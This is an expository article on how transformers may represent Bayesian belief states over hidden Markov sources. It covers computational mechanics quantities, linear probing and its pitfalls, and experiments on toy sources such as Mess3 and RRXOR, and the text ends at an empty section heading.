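# How causal masking, width and depth shape the world models that transformers learn

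## The question, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers train it on one task, which is to take the beginning of a text and assign a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) that might come next. The source, meaning the process that produces the text, is in some condition at each moment, and that condition affects what it produces next. The tokens so far are partial evidence of the condition, and a predictor that infers the condition from them can do better than one that only counts how often each token occurs.

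The standard method for optimal prediction is to apply Bayes' rule once per token. The predictor updates its current probabilities using the new token, then carries the result forward to the next update. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, through a fixed stack of layers, and does not carry probabilities forward from token to token in this way. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic conflict between what optimal prediction requires and what the architecture does. The conflict leaves open how accurately such a network can model the source of its data, and which properties of the data determine that accuracy.

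### Hidden states and beliefs

The mathematics is easiest to follow in a hidden Markov model (HMM), which is a source with a set of hidden states. At each step the source moves at random to another state, or back to the same one, and emits a token as it moves. An observer sees only the tokens. Each token x has a matrix Tₓ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j.

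What the observer can know is a belief state: a list b of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. When token x arrives, the update rule is

b′ = bTₓ / sum(bTₓ)

The new belief is the old belief multiplied by the token's transition matrix, then rescaled to sum to one. The sum in the denominator is the probability of seeing x at that moment, so the belief state and the matrices are enough to make the best possible prediction of the next token.

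*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a source called Zero-One-Random, which repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Its three hidden states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random bit next". Suppose an observer knows the cycle but joins it at an unknown moment, so each state has probability 1/3, and then sees a 1. A source in "0 next" could not have emitted it. A source in "1 next" would certainly have emitted it and moved to "random bit next", so that state gets a weight of 1/3. A source in "random bit next" would have emitted it half the time and moved to "0 next", which gets a weight of 1/6. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 for "random bit next" and 1/3 for "0 next". If a second 1 follows, only a source in "random bit next" could have emitted it, so the source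 must now be in "0 next".

| Tokens seen | "0 next" | "1 next" | "random bit next" | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of these rows give even odds for the next token but different odds for the token after it, so they describe different beliefs. A belief state therefore contains more information than the next-token prediction.

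The last two rows also show that order matters, because the hidden state moves. Seeing 0 and then 1 settles the state, while seeing 1 and then 0 leaves it open. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) uses the example of a game in which one player guesses a number that the other has fixed. The clues "above 50" and "below 80" leave the same candidates in either order because the number stays the same. When the state moves, what a clue implies depends on when it arrives.

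With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Zero-One-Random can produce only seven such points, because an observer who starts with equal probability on each state is certain of the state after at most three tokens. Other three-state sources produce infinitely many points, arranged in fractal patterns. The arrangement of all the points is the source's belief geometry.

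Shai and colleagues argue that their approach extends from a three-state toy to language, because any collection of token sequences counts as the output of some HMM, provided the HMM may have infinitely many states and statistics that change over time. Strings of matched brackets, for example, need an infinite chain of states to record how many brackets are still open. However, nobody can compute the true belief states of English and compare them with what a network represents. Board games fall between the three-state toy and English. The moves of a chess game fix the position completely, so a predictor that knows the rules need never be uncertain about the board. Its only difficulty is state tracking, which means computing the current state from a starting state and a sequence of changes.

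### What a causal transformer does with a text

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the standard anatomy. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector begins the residual stream at that position, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The length of the list is the same at every position and in every layer, and it is the network's width. Each layer has two modules, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both write by addition:

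stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

If we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the last vector in the stream is the embedding plus everything the modules have added. A transformer's depth is its number of layers.

Attention is the only module that carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that work side by side. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each with its own learned matrix. To update position d, the head takes the dot product of d's query with the key at every position s that it may read, and divides by the square root of the length of those vectors. It then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The results are the attention weights A(d, s). The head adds up the values with these weights, and a further matrix maps the total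 back into the residual stream:

update at d = sum of A(d, s) · v(s) over all positions s ≤ d

Here v(s) is the value at s after that last matrix. The condition s ≤ d is the causal mask, which lets a position read only itself and earlier positions. During training, the network predicts the next token at every position of a text in a single pass. Without the mask, it could copy each answer from the next position.

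The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the network converts these scores into probabilities. Training reduces the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over positions and texts. On average, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the source's. For an HMM, those probabilities are the sums in the update rule, which are computed from the belief state, so it is natural to look for the belief state inside the network.

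Bayes' rule is an awkward fit for a transformer. It multiplies matrices in the order of the tokens, whereas an attention head adds vectors, one for each token it reads. Also, every position in a layer uses the output of the layer below, so a result computed at position d − 1 in layer 5 cannot affect position d before layer 6. The transformer does have one large advantage, which is that position d can attend to all earlier positions and so use the evidence there directly, without depending on the result from position d − 1.

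### Linear probes

Researchers usually test whether a trained network holds a belief state by fitting a linear probe to its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They record the activation vector a at a chosen place in the network for many contexts and compute the correct belief b for each. Then they use linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that bring Wa + c closest to b, and check the fit on held-out contexts. A good fit on those contexts means that weighted sums of the activations are enough to recover the belief.

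The probe is limited to a linear map because a more flexible one might do the inference itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the safeguards against this. One is a control task, in which the experimenter assigns labels at random and measures how well the probe learns them. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise and reveals little about the network. Decoders with more structure are more likely to do the inference themselves. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) cautions that a decoder with the update rule built in can accumulate clues over several sentences and carry out the update itself.

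Even a clean linear fit doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe found. The experimenter trains the probe separately, after training the network, so a good fit establishes only a correlation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different descriptions of the state may be decodable from the same activations, in which case probes cannot identify which one affects the output. Intervention gives stronger evidence. Barez and colleagues describe two tests. One deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures whether the predictions get worse. The other transplants the relevant component from one input to another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If deletion has no effect, the network may still use the information, since it can hold a second copy.

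A failed probe is weak evidence too. The network may encode the quantity in a curved form, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong description of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the board game Othello. "Black or white" and "mine or yours" describe the same stones, but linear probes succeed with one description and fail with the other. Shai and colleagues point to a more extreme case, a transformer with weights set by hand. It perfectly predicts a source that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), but its activations do not represent the belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore does not guarantee a linear representation, and experiments are needed to find out whether training tends to produce one.

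### Three senses of "world model"

People who disagree about whether language models have world models often mean different things by the term. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes that it describes a function, not an architecture, and reserves it for systems whose internal state also reflects the consequences of an agent's actions. A weaker definition is enough for networks that only predict sequences, but it still covers three separate achievements.

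One is knowing the source's rules: which states exist, which moves lead from one to another and which tokens each move can emit. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define this by behaviour alone, for sources in which the tokens determine the state. A model has recovered the rules if the sequences it can generate from any point are exactly the ones the source allows. They prove that a model meets this definition if the next tokens it can generate are always exactly the ones the source allows. Being almost always right guarantees much less. Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. A test of single tokens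 can also miss the difference between two states, because telling them apart may take a long continuation.

Shai and colleagues distinguish learning the structure of the source from inferring, in a given text, which state the source is in. For example, the observer of Zero-One-Random knew the rules from the start but still had to work out the phase of the cycle. A model tracks the state well to the extent that its predictions after each context, including those about the distant future, match those that follow from the correct belief.

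In the remaining sense, a world model is a state that one can read from the network's activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a simple map, such as a linear one, from the activations to a simplified description of the world. They do not accept perfect performance as a substitute, because a lookup table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game in any useful sense. To rule out trivial successes, they call the model "learned" only if no equally simple map recovers the state from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output. They call it "causal" if the recovered state governs some aspect of what the network then produces.

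Zero-One-Random shows why the "emergent" condition matters. The unembedding can compute the next-token probabilities from the final residual stream, so the stream must hold some information about the belief. If a probe can also separate the three beliefs that give even odds for the next token, the stream holds information that the next-token prediction does not contain.

A model can have one of these achievements without the others, so each needs its own kind of evidence. Tests of whether a model's output obeys the rules of a game or the layout of a map give evidence about whether it knows the rules. Probes give evidence about the readable state, but they can mislead about the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, another 2026 paper, repeats the warning that a probe may make an unsound model look sound. Interventions and analyses of what the attention heads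 compute connect a readable state to tracking. The theory of optimal prediction describes what perfect tracking would involve for any predictor. Proofs about what transformers can compute also concern tracking, but they establish only whether some setting of the weights would succeed, not whether training would find it.

### Mask, width and depth against the source

The causal mask determines which evidence can reach a position and prevents later tokens from revising what earlier positions have computed. Width limits how much of a belief one position can hold. A belief over n hidden states contains n − 1 independent numbers. Shai and colleagues expect this to exceed the width of the residual stream for board games or natural language, so that a network could represent the belief only in compressed form. Depth limits how many operations can build on one another. Mozer and colleagues argue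 that if each new state depends on the previous one in an arbitrary way, its representation must sit in a higher layer than the last, until no layers remain. They add that for some sources the chain of updates reduces to a function that a transformer can compute in one step.

The mask, width and depth limit how well a transformer can represent the hidden state, but whether those limits matter depends on the source. Zero-One-Random is very easy for a transformer. Its beliefs contain two independent numbers, and the last three tokens always determine the state, so a network that attends to those tokens can skip the recursion. The same small network would fall short on a source that has many more hidden states, whose next token depends on the distant past, or whose state changes permit no shortcut. Measures of entropy and complexity quantify some of these demands.

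## What a source of data demands of any predictor

Some of what a data source requires of a predictor is the same for a transformer, a recurrent network or a person. Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes these requirements. Its central concept is the minimum a predictor must remember about the past to forecast the future as well as possible.

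### Causal states

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two pasts in the same group if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after either one. Each group is a causal state. One way to find the groups is to put together pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token, then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then for the next three, and so on.

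Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a predictor given only the causal state forecasts as well as one given the entire past. They also prove that no equally good summary of the past is smaller, because one can always work out the causal state from such a summary. An equally good summary of the same size is the same set of states under other names. The proofs assume that the source's statistics don't change over time and that the predictor already has all the probabilities, so they don't show how hard the causal states are to learn.

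The result also assumes that the predictor must forecast futures of every length. If two causal states differ only in their predictions beyond the next ten tokens, a predictor that never has to forecast further ahead can merge them and save memory.

### The two test sources

Much of the research on belief states in transformers uses two small sources. One is Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), the source that the hand-set transformer predicted, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. Its generator has five states: "start of cycle", "first bit was 0", "first bit was 1", "0 next" and "1 next". These are also its causal states once the past is long enough to determine which state the source is in.

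Three of the five states give even odds for the next token. After "first bit was 0" the next two tokens always match, and after "first bit was 1" they always differ, but neither fact helps predict the next token. If a predictor that carries its memory forward merges these two states, it loses nothing immediately, but it can only guess when the exclusive-or arrives. Its average loss rises from 2/3 of a bit per token to a full bit, the same as treating the whole sequence as coin flips. Shai and colleagues argue more generally that a difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference in some next token, and a predictor that has discarded the distinction by then will predict that token less well.

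The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which can use only the memory they carry forward. A transformer can attend to the first bit again when it has to predict the exclusive-or. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesize that in transformers the distinction must be present somewhere across the layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last layer.

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At every step the source stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x, or moves to each of the other two states with probability x. It then emits the token for the state it is now in with probability α, and each of the other tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. A small x makes states persist, and a large α makes tokens reliable evidence of the state. At α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information about the state. The transition matrices that Shai and colleagues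 used correspond to x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues used x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 for one of their main examples, so their states change more often and their tokens are less reliable.

### Randomness, shared information and memory

The entropy rate of a source is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next token when a predictor makes perfect use of an unlimited past. No predictor can achieve a long-run average loss below this rate. In RRXOR, two of every three tokens are fair coin flips with one bit of entropy each, and the third can be predicted with certainty, so the entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per token.

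Sources with the same entropy rate can differ greatly in structure. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* compares RRXOR with two simpler binary sources that also have a rate of 2/3. The golden mean process emits random bits, except that every 0 is followed by a 1. The even process emits 1s only in runs of even length. Predicting the golden mean process requires only the last token. Predicting the even process requires knowing whether the length of the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. RRXOR requires the phase of the cycle and the bits already emitted in it.

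The excess entropy captures part of this difference. It is the mutual information between the past and the future, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. A predictor that starts with no context has a loss above the entropy rate on its early tokens. If it predicts as well as its context allows, these extra losses add up to the excess entropy. The total is about 0.25 bits for the golden mean process, 0.9 for the even process and 2.25 for RRXOR. For RRXOR, the phase of the cycle contributes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the bits already emitted contribute another 2/3 on average. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives 2 bits for RRXOR, on the grounds that a predictor must know which of four pairs of random bits occurred, but this leaves out the phase.

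Statistical complexity is the average number of bits needed to record which causal state the source is in. RRXOR spends a third of its time in "start of cycle" and a sixth in each of the other four states, so its statistical complexity is

(1/3) · log₂ 3 + 4 · (1/6) · log₂ 6 ≈ 2.25 bits

For RRXOR, the statistical complexity equals the excess entropy. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the excess entropy never exceeds the statistical complexity, and that the two are equal only if the future eventually reveals which causal state the source was in. In the golden mean process, the future often doesn't reveal this. A predictor must know whether the last token was a 0, which takes 0.92 bits on average, but if a 1 comes next, nothing in the future shows whether that 1 was forced or happened by chance. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) calls the gap between the two quantities crypticity,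 and describes it as information that is needed for prediction now but that the process must later erase. When the gap is large, a source can have almost no visible statistical pattern and still require a lot of memory to predict.

### Synchronisation and mixing

An observer synchronises to a source when the tokens leave only one possible hidden state. With Zero-One-Random this takes at most three tokens. With RRXOR there is no upper limit, because a run of zeros of any length fits all three phases of the cycle. Long delays are rare, though, because an observer with a wrong hypothesis about the phase checks the wrong triples of tokens, and each of these obeys the exclusive-or rule by chance half the time. The chance that a given wrong hypothesis survives therefore halves with every three tokens. This is close to a numerical fit in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, in which the extra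 loss from having only a finite context halves about every 3.3 tokens.

RRXOR has 36 belief states but only five generator states because an observer has to synchronise with the generator, which means working out which state it is in. The observer is certain of the generator's state in five of the belief states and has only partial knowledge in the other 31. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls states like these 31 transient, because the observer passes through them on the way to certainty and does not return, and treats them as a reflection of the computational effort that synchronising takes.

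*Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) gives a general way to tell the two kinds of source apart. It treats the belief states as the states of a new Markov chain and examines the eigenvalues of that chain's transition matrix, which determine how fast uncertainty decays. If the transient part has only zero eigenvalues, the source has finite Markov order, so a fixed number of recent tokens is always enough for optimal prediction. Nonzero eigenvalues produce a tail of uncertainty that shrinks by a constant factor per token but never reaches zero. The even process has such a tail despite having only two hidden states. If a text opens with a run of 1s, the observer can't know whether the run is odd or even so far until a 0 ends it. A predictor with a limited context window loses a little accuracy on any source of this kind, however well it uses the window.

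Mixing speed is how quickly a source's present state stops depending on its earlier ones. A predictor has to use older tokens when the source mixes slowly. In Mess3, the evidence that a single token gives about the hidden state is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each later step. When x = 0.05 this factor is 0.85, so about 20% of the evidence remains after ten steps. When x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and only about 0.3% remains. At x = 1/3 each state is independent of the previous one, so the past doesn't help with prediction.

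How fast a process mixes doesn't determine how easily an observer can synchronise to it. RRXOR never mixes completely, because its phase now fixes its phase three thousand tokens later, yet observers synchronise to it quickly. Mess3 does mix, but no observer can ever be certain of its state, since every token could have come from any of its three states.

### Why predicting can need more than generating

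A generator only has to produce sequences with the right probabilities. It moves to its next state at random, while a predictor has to infer that state from the tokens alone. In RRXOR, a predictor that has synchronised, meaning that it has identified the current state, can track the state exactly from then on, because the current state and the next token together always determine the next state. Generators with this property are called unifilar.

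Without this property, a three-state generator can require infinitely many predictive states. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* includes an example, the simple nondeterministic source, that one can work out by hand. Call its states P, Q and R, and let it choose between two options with equal probability at every step:

- From P it stays or moves to Q, and emits 0 either way.
- From Q it stays and emits 0, or moves to R and emits 1.
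- From R it moves to P or Q, and emits 0 either way.

After each 1, the observer knows that the source is in R. After one 0, P and Q are equally likely, and after n zeros in a row the probability of P is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the next token is a 1 is half the probability of Q, which is n/(2(n + 1)). This is different for every n, so an optimal predictor has to count the zeros since the last 1, with no upper limit. But long runs are rare, so the statistical complexity calculated from these probabilities is only about 2.7 bits. The excess entropy is even smaller, at about 0.15 bits, and one could not infer from it that the number of causal states is infinite.

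Mess3 is more demanding. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, an observer who starts with equal probability on each state and sees an A gives state 1 a probability of 0.85. A second A raises this to 0.975, a third to 0.988, and further As move it towards about 0.989. Each A gives a new belief, and a B or C at any point moves the belief in a different direction, so the possible beliefs branch with every token and in the long run trace out a fractal inside the triangle. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) describes this as typical of generators that are not unifilar. The probability is spread over so many beliefs that no finite number of bits can record exactly which one applies, so the statistical complexity is infinite.

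To compare such sources, Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast the complexity grows with precision. Divide the space of beliefs into small cells of side ε, and count the bits needed on average to record which cell the belief is in. For small ε the count grows as

bits ≈ d · log₂(1/ε)

so each halving of the cell size adds d bits. They call d the statistical complexity dimension. It can't exceed N − 1 for a generator with N states, which makes it at most 2 for Mess3. Its value depends on two competing effects. New tokens spread the possible beliefs apart at a rate set by the entropy rate, while each update also pulls nearby beliefs closer together. For a two-state generator with infinitely many beliefs, d is the entropy rate divided by the rate of contraction, provided that different tokens send beliefs to regions that don't overlap. If the regions overlap, as they do for some settings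 of Mess3, the method gives only an upper bound.

The entropy rate of Mess3 is also harder to find, because averaging over generator states, which works for RRXOR, is valid only for unifilar generators. With the settings used by Shai and colleagues, the uncertainty per token is about 1.00 bit for an observer who can see the hidden state, 1.17 bits for one who remembers only the last two tokens, and 1.24 bits for one who remembers only the last token. The entropy rate must therefore lie between 1.00 and 1.17 bits per token.

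A set of beliefs can be elaborate without reflecting a real demand on the predictor. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state generator whose belief states form an infinite fractal, although its output is a sequence of fair coin flips. All those beliefs lead to the same predictions, so there is only one causal state and nothing to remember. Such cases are rare and easy to detect, but they show that the belief geometry depends on the choice of generator, and infinitely many generators can produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to learn the geometry of the minimal generator.

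### Dimensions, bits and states

The table compares four sources. Coordinates are the independent numbers in a belief, and the belief states include the transient ones. The Mess3 figures are for x = 0.05 and α = 0.85.

| | Zero-One-Random | RRXOR | Simple nondeterministic source | Mess3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator states | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Belief states | 7 | 36 | infinitely many | infinitely many |
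| Coordinates of a belief | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy rate (bits per token) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.00 to 1.17 |
| Excess entropy (bits) | 1.58 | 2.25 | 0.15 | at most 1.58 |
| Statistical complexity (bits) | 1.58 | 2.25 | about 2.7 | infinite |

The number of belief states, the number of bits and the number of dimensions are separate demands, and a source can be easy in one respect and hard in another. RRXOR has few belief states and needs few bits, but specifying a belief state takes four coordinates. Mess3 has infinitely many belief states and needs unlimited bits to record them exactly, but two real-valued coordinates are enough to specify any of them.

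Each demand affects a different resource of a network. A lookup table needs one entry per belief state, so no finite table can be exact for Mess3. Two real numbers can represent any Mess3 belief, but the infinite statistical complexity means that they would need unlimited precision to represent every belief exactly. In practice, a network can round them with little loss of accuracy, because nearby beliefs give nearly the same forecasts. RRXOR's 36 beliefs could in principle be stored as points on a line, but no linear map could then recover all four coordinates. These coordinate counts assume that the generator is an ordinary HMM, and more general generators, including quantum ones, sometimes need fewer coordinates.

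### When the direction of reading matters

The memory needed for prediction can also depend on whether a sequence is read forwards or backwards. Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009), in *Time's Barbed Arrow*, call this causal irreversibility. A stationary source can have a different statistical complexity in each direction, even though its entropy rate is the same in both, as is its excess entropy, because mutual information is symmetric.

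Their example is the random insertion process. It emits a random bit. If the bit is 1, it emits another 1. If the bit is 0, it emits another random bit and then a 1. The process then repeats, so the output is a chain of blocks. With fair bits, half of the blocks are 11, a quarter are 001 and a quarter are 011.

A forward reader who has synchronised always knows the position in the block. The first bit shows whether the block has two tokens or three, and three causal states are enough: a new block is about to start, a random bit comes next, or a closing 1 comes next. A backward reader sees the closing 1 first. If the next token is also a 1, the block may be 11 and already complete, or 011 with the 0 still to come. The reader needs a fourth causal state to track both possibilities.

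The statistical complexity is 1.52 bits forwards and 1.85 bits backwards, although the entropy rate (0.6 bits per token) and the excess entropy (1.25 bits) are the same in both directions. A language model with a causal mask predicts in one direction only, so the forward figure applies to it. Training it on the same text in reverse would not change the lowest achievable loss, but the state it had to track could be larger or smaller.

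## Whether trained transformers hold the belief state at all

A trained network never predicts perfectly, and its training data contain only tokens, so it might predict well without forming belief states. For the first direct test, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from Mess3 and, separately, from RRXOR. Each network had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. It read at most ten tokens at a time and trained for a million steps, each on 64 freshly generated sequences.

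The contexts were short enough for the researchers to run every possible sequence through the trained network and calculate the exact belief state for each. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the belief states from the activations. The theory had specified the target in advance, including the details of Mess3's fractal, so the experiment could have failed.

### Mess3 and RRXOR

For Mess3, the probe found a plane in the 64-dimensional final residual stream on which the activations form the fractal of belief states. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, on coordinates that run from 0 to 1.

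A regression with 64 inputs can sometimes produce a striking picture by accident, so Shai and colleagues ran three controls. They fitted the probe at several checkpoints during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually and the error shrank as the next-token loss fell. They fitted it on a random 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar to that of the full fit. They also shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which keeps the shape of the target but breaks its connection to the inputs. The best linear map then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

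The controls make it unlikely that the picture is an artefact of the regression. They don't show that the network holds more than its next-token forecast, because in Mess3 the forecast determines the belief. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used,

chance that the next token is A = 0.114 + 0.659 · (probability of state 1)

and the same formula links B to state 2 and C to state 3. A network has to compute these chances to do its task, so it might contain the belief only as a by-product. The linear fit is still not quite automatic. The unembedding produces scores that are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, while the belief is a linear function of the probabilities themselves. If the stream held nothing but the scores, a linear probe would recover a bent version of the triangle.

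RRXOR is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The probe failed on every individual layer, including the final residual stream. But when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations from all layers at a position, a linear map recovered the belief geometry. They then measured how far apart the map placed pairs of belief states. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token predictions explained only 31%.

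The 95% figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers fitted the map to the true beliefs. Joining the layers also gives the regression at least 256 numbers per context, while RRXOR allows only 1,046 different contexts of one to ten tokens. That many random numbers would account for about a quarter of the variation in the beliefs, so chance alone can't explain such a close fit, but a test on held-out RRXOR contexts would make the result firmer. The map also separates beliefs with identical next-token forecasts. This finding is more informative, because the map could not separate them if the network's layers contained only the forecast.

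### Why a transformer may spread the belief over several layers

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can read what it computed at earlier positions. In the third layer, for example, attention at position d + 1 reads what position d contained after two layers. Later positions can therefore use a result from the lower layers at d even if the upper layers at d overwrite it. The last layer's output at d goes only to the unembedding, so it needs to contain only enough to compute the scores for the next token.

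In RRXOR, the unembedding doesn't need to distinguish a first bit of 0 from a first bit of 1, and the position that must predict the exclusive-or can get the first bit from a lower layer. Training therefore doesn't push the last layer to preserve the distinction. In Mess3, different beliefs always give different forecasts, so the last layer has to preserve the distinctions between them. Shai and colleagues note a similar pattern in language models, where information about tokens further ahead is most accessible in the middle layers.

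This explains why the probe fails on the last layer of the RRXOR network, but not why it fails on each of the earlier layers. The network may compute some coordinates of the belief state in lower layers and others in higher layers, and overwrite the first group before it has finished the second.

### What a successful probe leaves open

The hand-set transformer for RRXOR, which Rick Goldstein built at a computational mechanics hackathon in June 2024, proves that a network can predict perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. A network could, for example, hold the last two random bits as separate numbers in its residual stream. An MLP can compute their exclusive-or, but no weighted sum of the two bits equals it, so a linear probe on that stream could not distinguish "0 next" from "1 next". The linear representation of these beliefs in trained networks is therefore an empirical finding,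 and it might not hold for other sources or training methods.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, if the belief is easy to recover from the last few tokens. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on three sources. Each source had four hidden states and six tokens, but they differed in how much a token reveals about the state. On the most revealing source, a linear probe accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the beliefs. A probe on an untrained transformer of the same design was almost as accurate, and a probe given only the last four tokens was slightly more accurate. On the other two sources, the trained network had no advantage over the untrained one, and the four-token probe was clearly more accurate than the probes on either network.

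Training made a much larger difference in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025), where networks with random weights gave poor fits on Mess3 and two other sources. The choice of source may explain part of the disagreement. In Abdullah X's sources, even the longest-lasting evidence about the hidden state keeps only about 65% of its strength at each step, compared with 85% in Mess3, so the last few tokens contain most of the information a predictor can use. He also stopped training as soon as the loss came within about 0.03 bits per token of the optimum. A high probe score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores obtained from an untrained network and from the recent tokens alone on the same source.

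Neither control shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), using the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They fitted an ordinary linear probe just before the unembedding, where it recovered the beliefs almost perfectly. They then shifted the activations by the amount that, according to the probe, corresponds to a chosen change in belief. This hardly changed the network's next-token probabilities, which would have moved to the values implied by the new belief if the network used the probe's directions.

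The explanation lies in how linear regression sets its weights. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

weight = (covariance with the belief) / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of contexts and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A direction along which the activations barely vary then gets an enormous weight if it has even a slight covariance with the belief. In this network, one direction with almost no variance held over 90% of the probe's squared weight. A positive λ keeps the denominator away from zero and reduces the influence of such directions.

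Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and chose the one whose probe steered the output best. Compared with the ordinary probe, this probe's error was about 110 times smaller in steering but about 40 times larger in recovering beliefs, and it visibly distorted the triangle. Testing on held-out contexts would not have revealed the ordinary probe's weaker steering, because that probe still recovered beliefs far more accurately there, so the 20% and 80% split doesn't answer this objection.

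The result weakens the claim that the network predicts from an exact copy of the fractal, but some distortion was unavoidable at that point in the network. Only the unembedding comes after it, and the unembedding reads out log-probabilities, in which the triangle is bent even for a perfect predictor. The undistorted beliefs that the ordinary probe found may be left over from computation in earlier layers. Abdullah X also intervened only after the last layer. He replaced activations there with activations from other contexts, and the output changed much less when the two contexts belonged to the same inferred state. Neither experiment tests whether later layers or positions use the belief, which would require intervening earlier in the network.

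### How close training comes to the exact beliefs

If a network were approaching the exact Bayesian beliefs, the probe's error should keep falling as training continues. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) checked this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, using the same source and essentially the same architecture as Shai and colleagues. He trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps, ten times as long as they had, and measured the error of a probe on the final layer throughout. After an initial phase, the error fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of training time reduced it by about the same proportion. The gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss shrank similarly.

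He trained another network for 100 million steps. Its probe error fell for about 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to level off. He suggests this happened because a finite transformer can't compute the Bayesian beliefs exactly, so it converges on a slightly different representation that it can compute.

A toy model shows how this would produce the observed curve. Let γ(n) be the activations after n steps, α the representation they converge on, and β an exact encoding of the Bayesian beliefs, with δ = β − α as the small difference between the two. Suppose that the squared distance from γ(n) to α falls as a power law, A·n^(−E), where A and E are positive constants. The squared distance to the exact beliefs is then

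‖β − γ(n)‖² = A·n^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training the first term is much larger than the others, so the error looks like a power law. Late in training the first two terms vanish and the error stays at ‖δ‖². In between, the activations may pass close to β on their way to α. The middle term then makes the error dip below its final value.

Farrugia-Roberts derived the model when the long run had reached about 50 million steps and the error had already changed direction. The error then levelled off, as the model had predicted, which counts in its favour. But the evidence is one run from one random starting point. With the simplifying assumption that the angle between δ and γ(n) − α is constant, the model doesn't match the measured curve, and he calls it merely illustrative. Other causes, such as the random fluctuations of training on small batches, could produce a similar curve.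 The probe's error may also depend on directions that have no effect on the output, as Emneby and colleagues found in their network.

Repeating the long run from other starting points would show whether the turn is typical. Training larger networks would test the explanation, since they should be able to compute something closer to the exact beliefs and so level off at a lower error. Even if both tests succeed, the question of cause would remain, because, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, the fact that representation and prediction improve together doesn't establish that one causes the other.

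### What depends on the architecture

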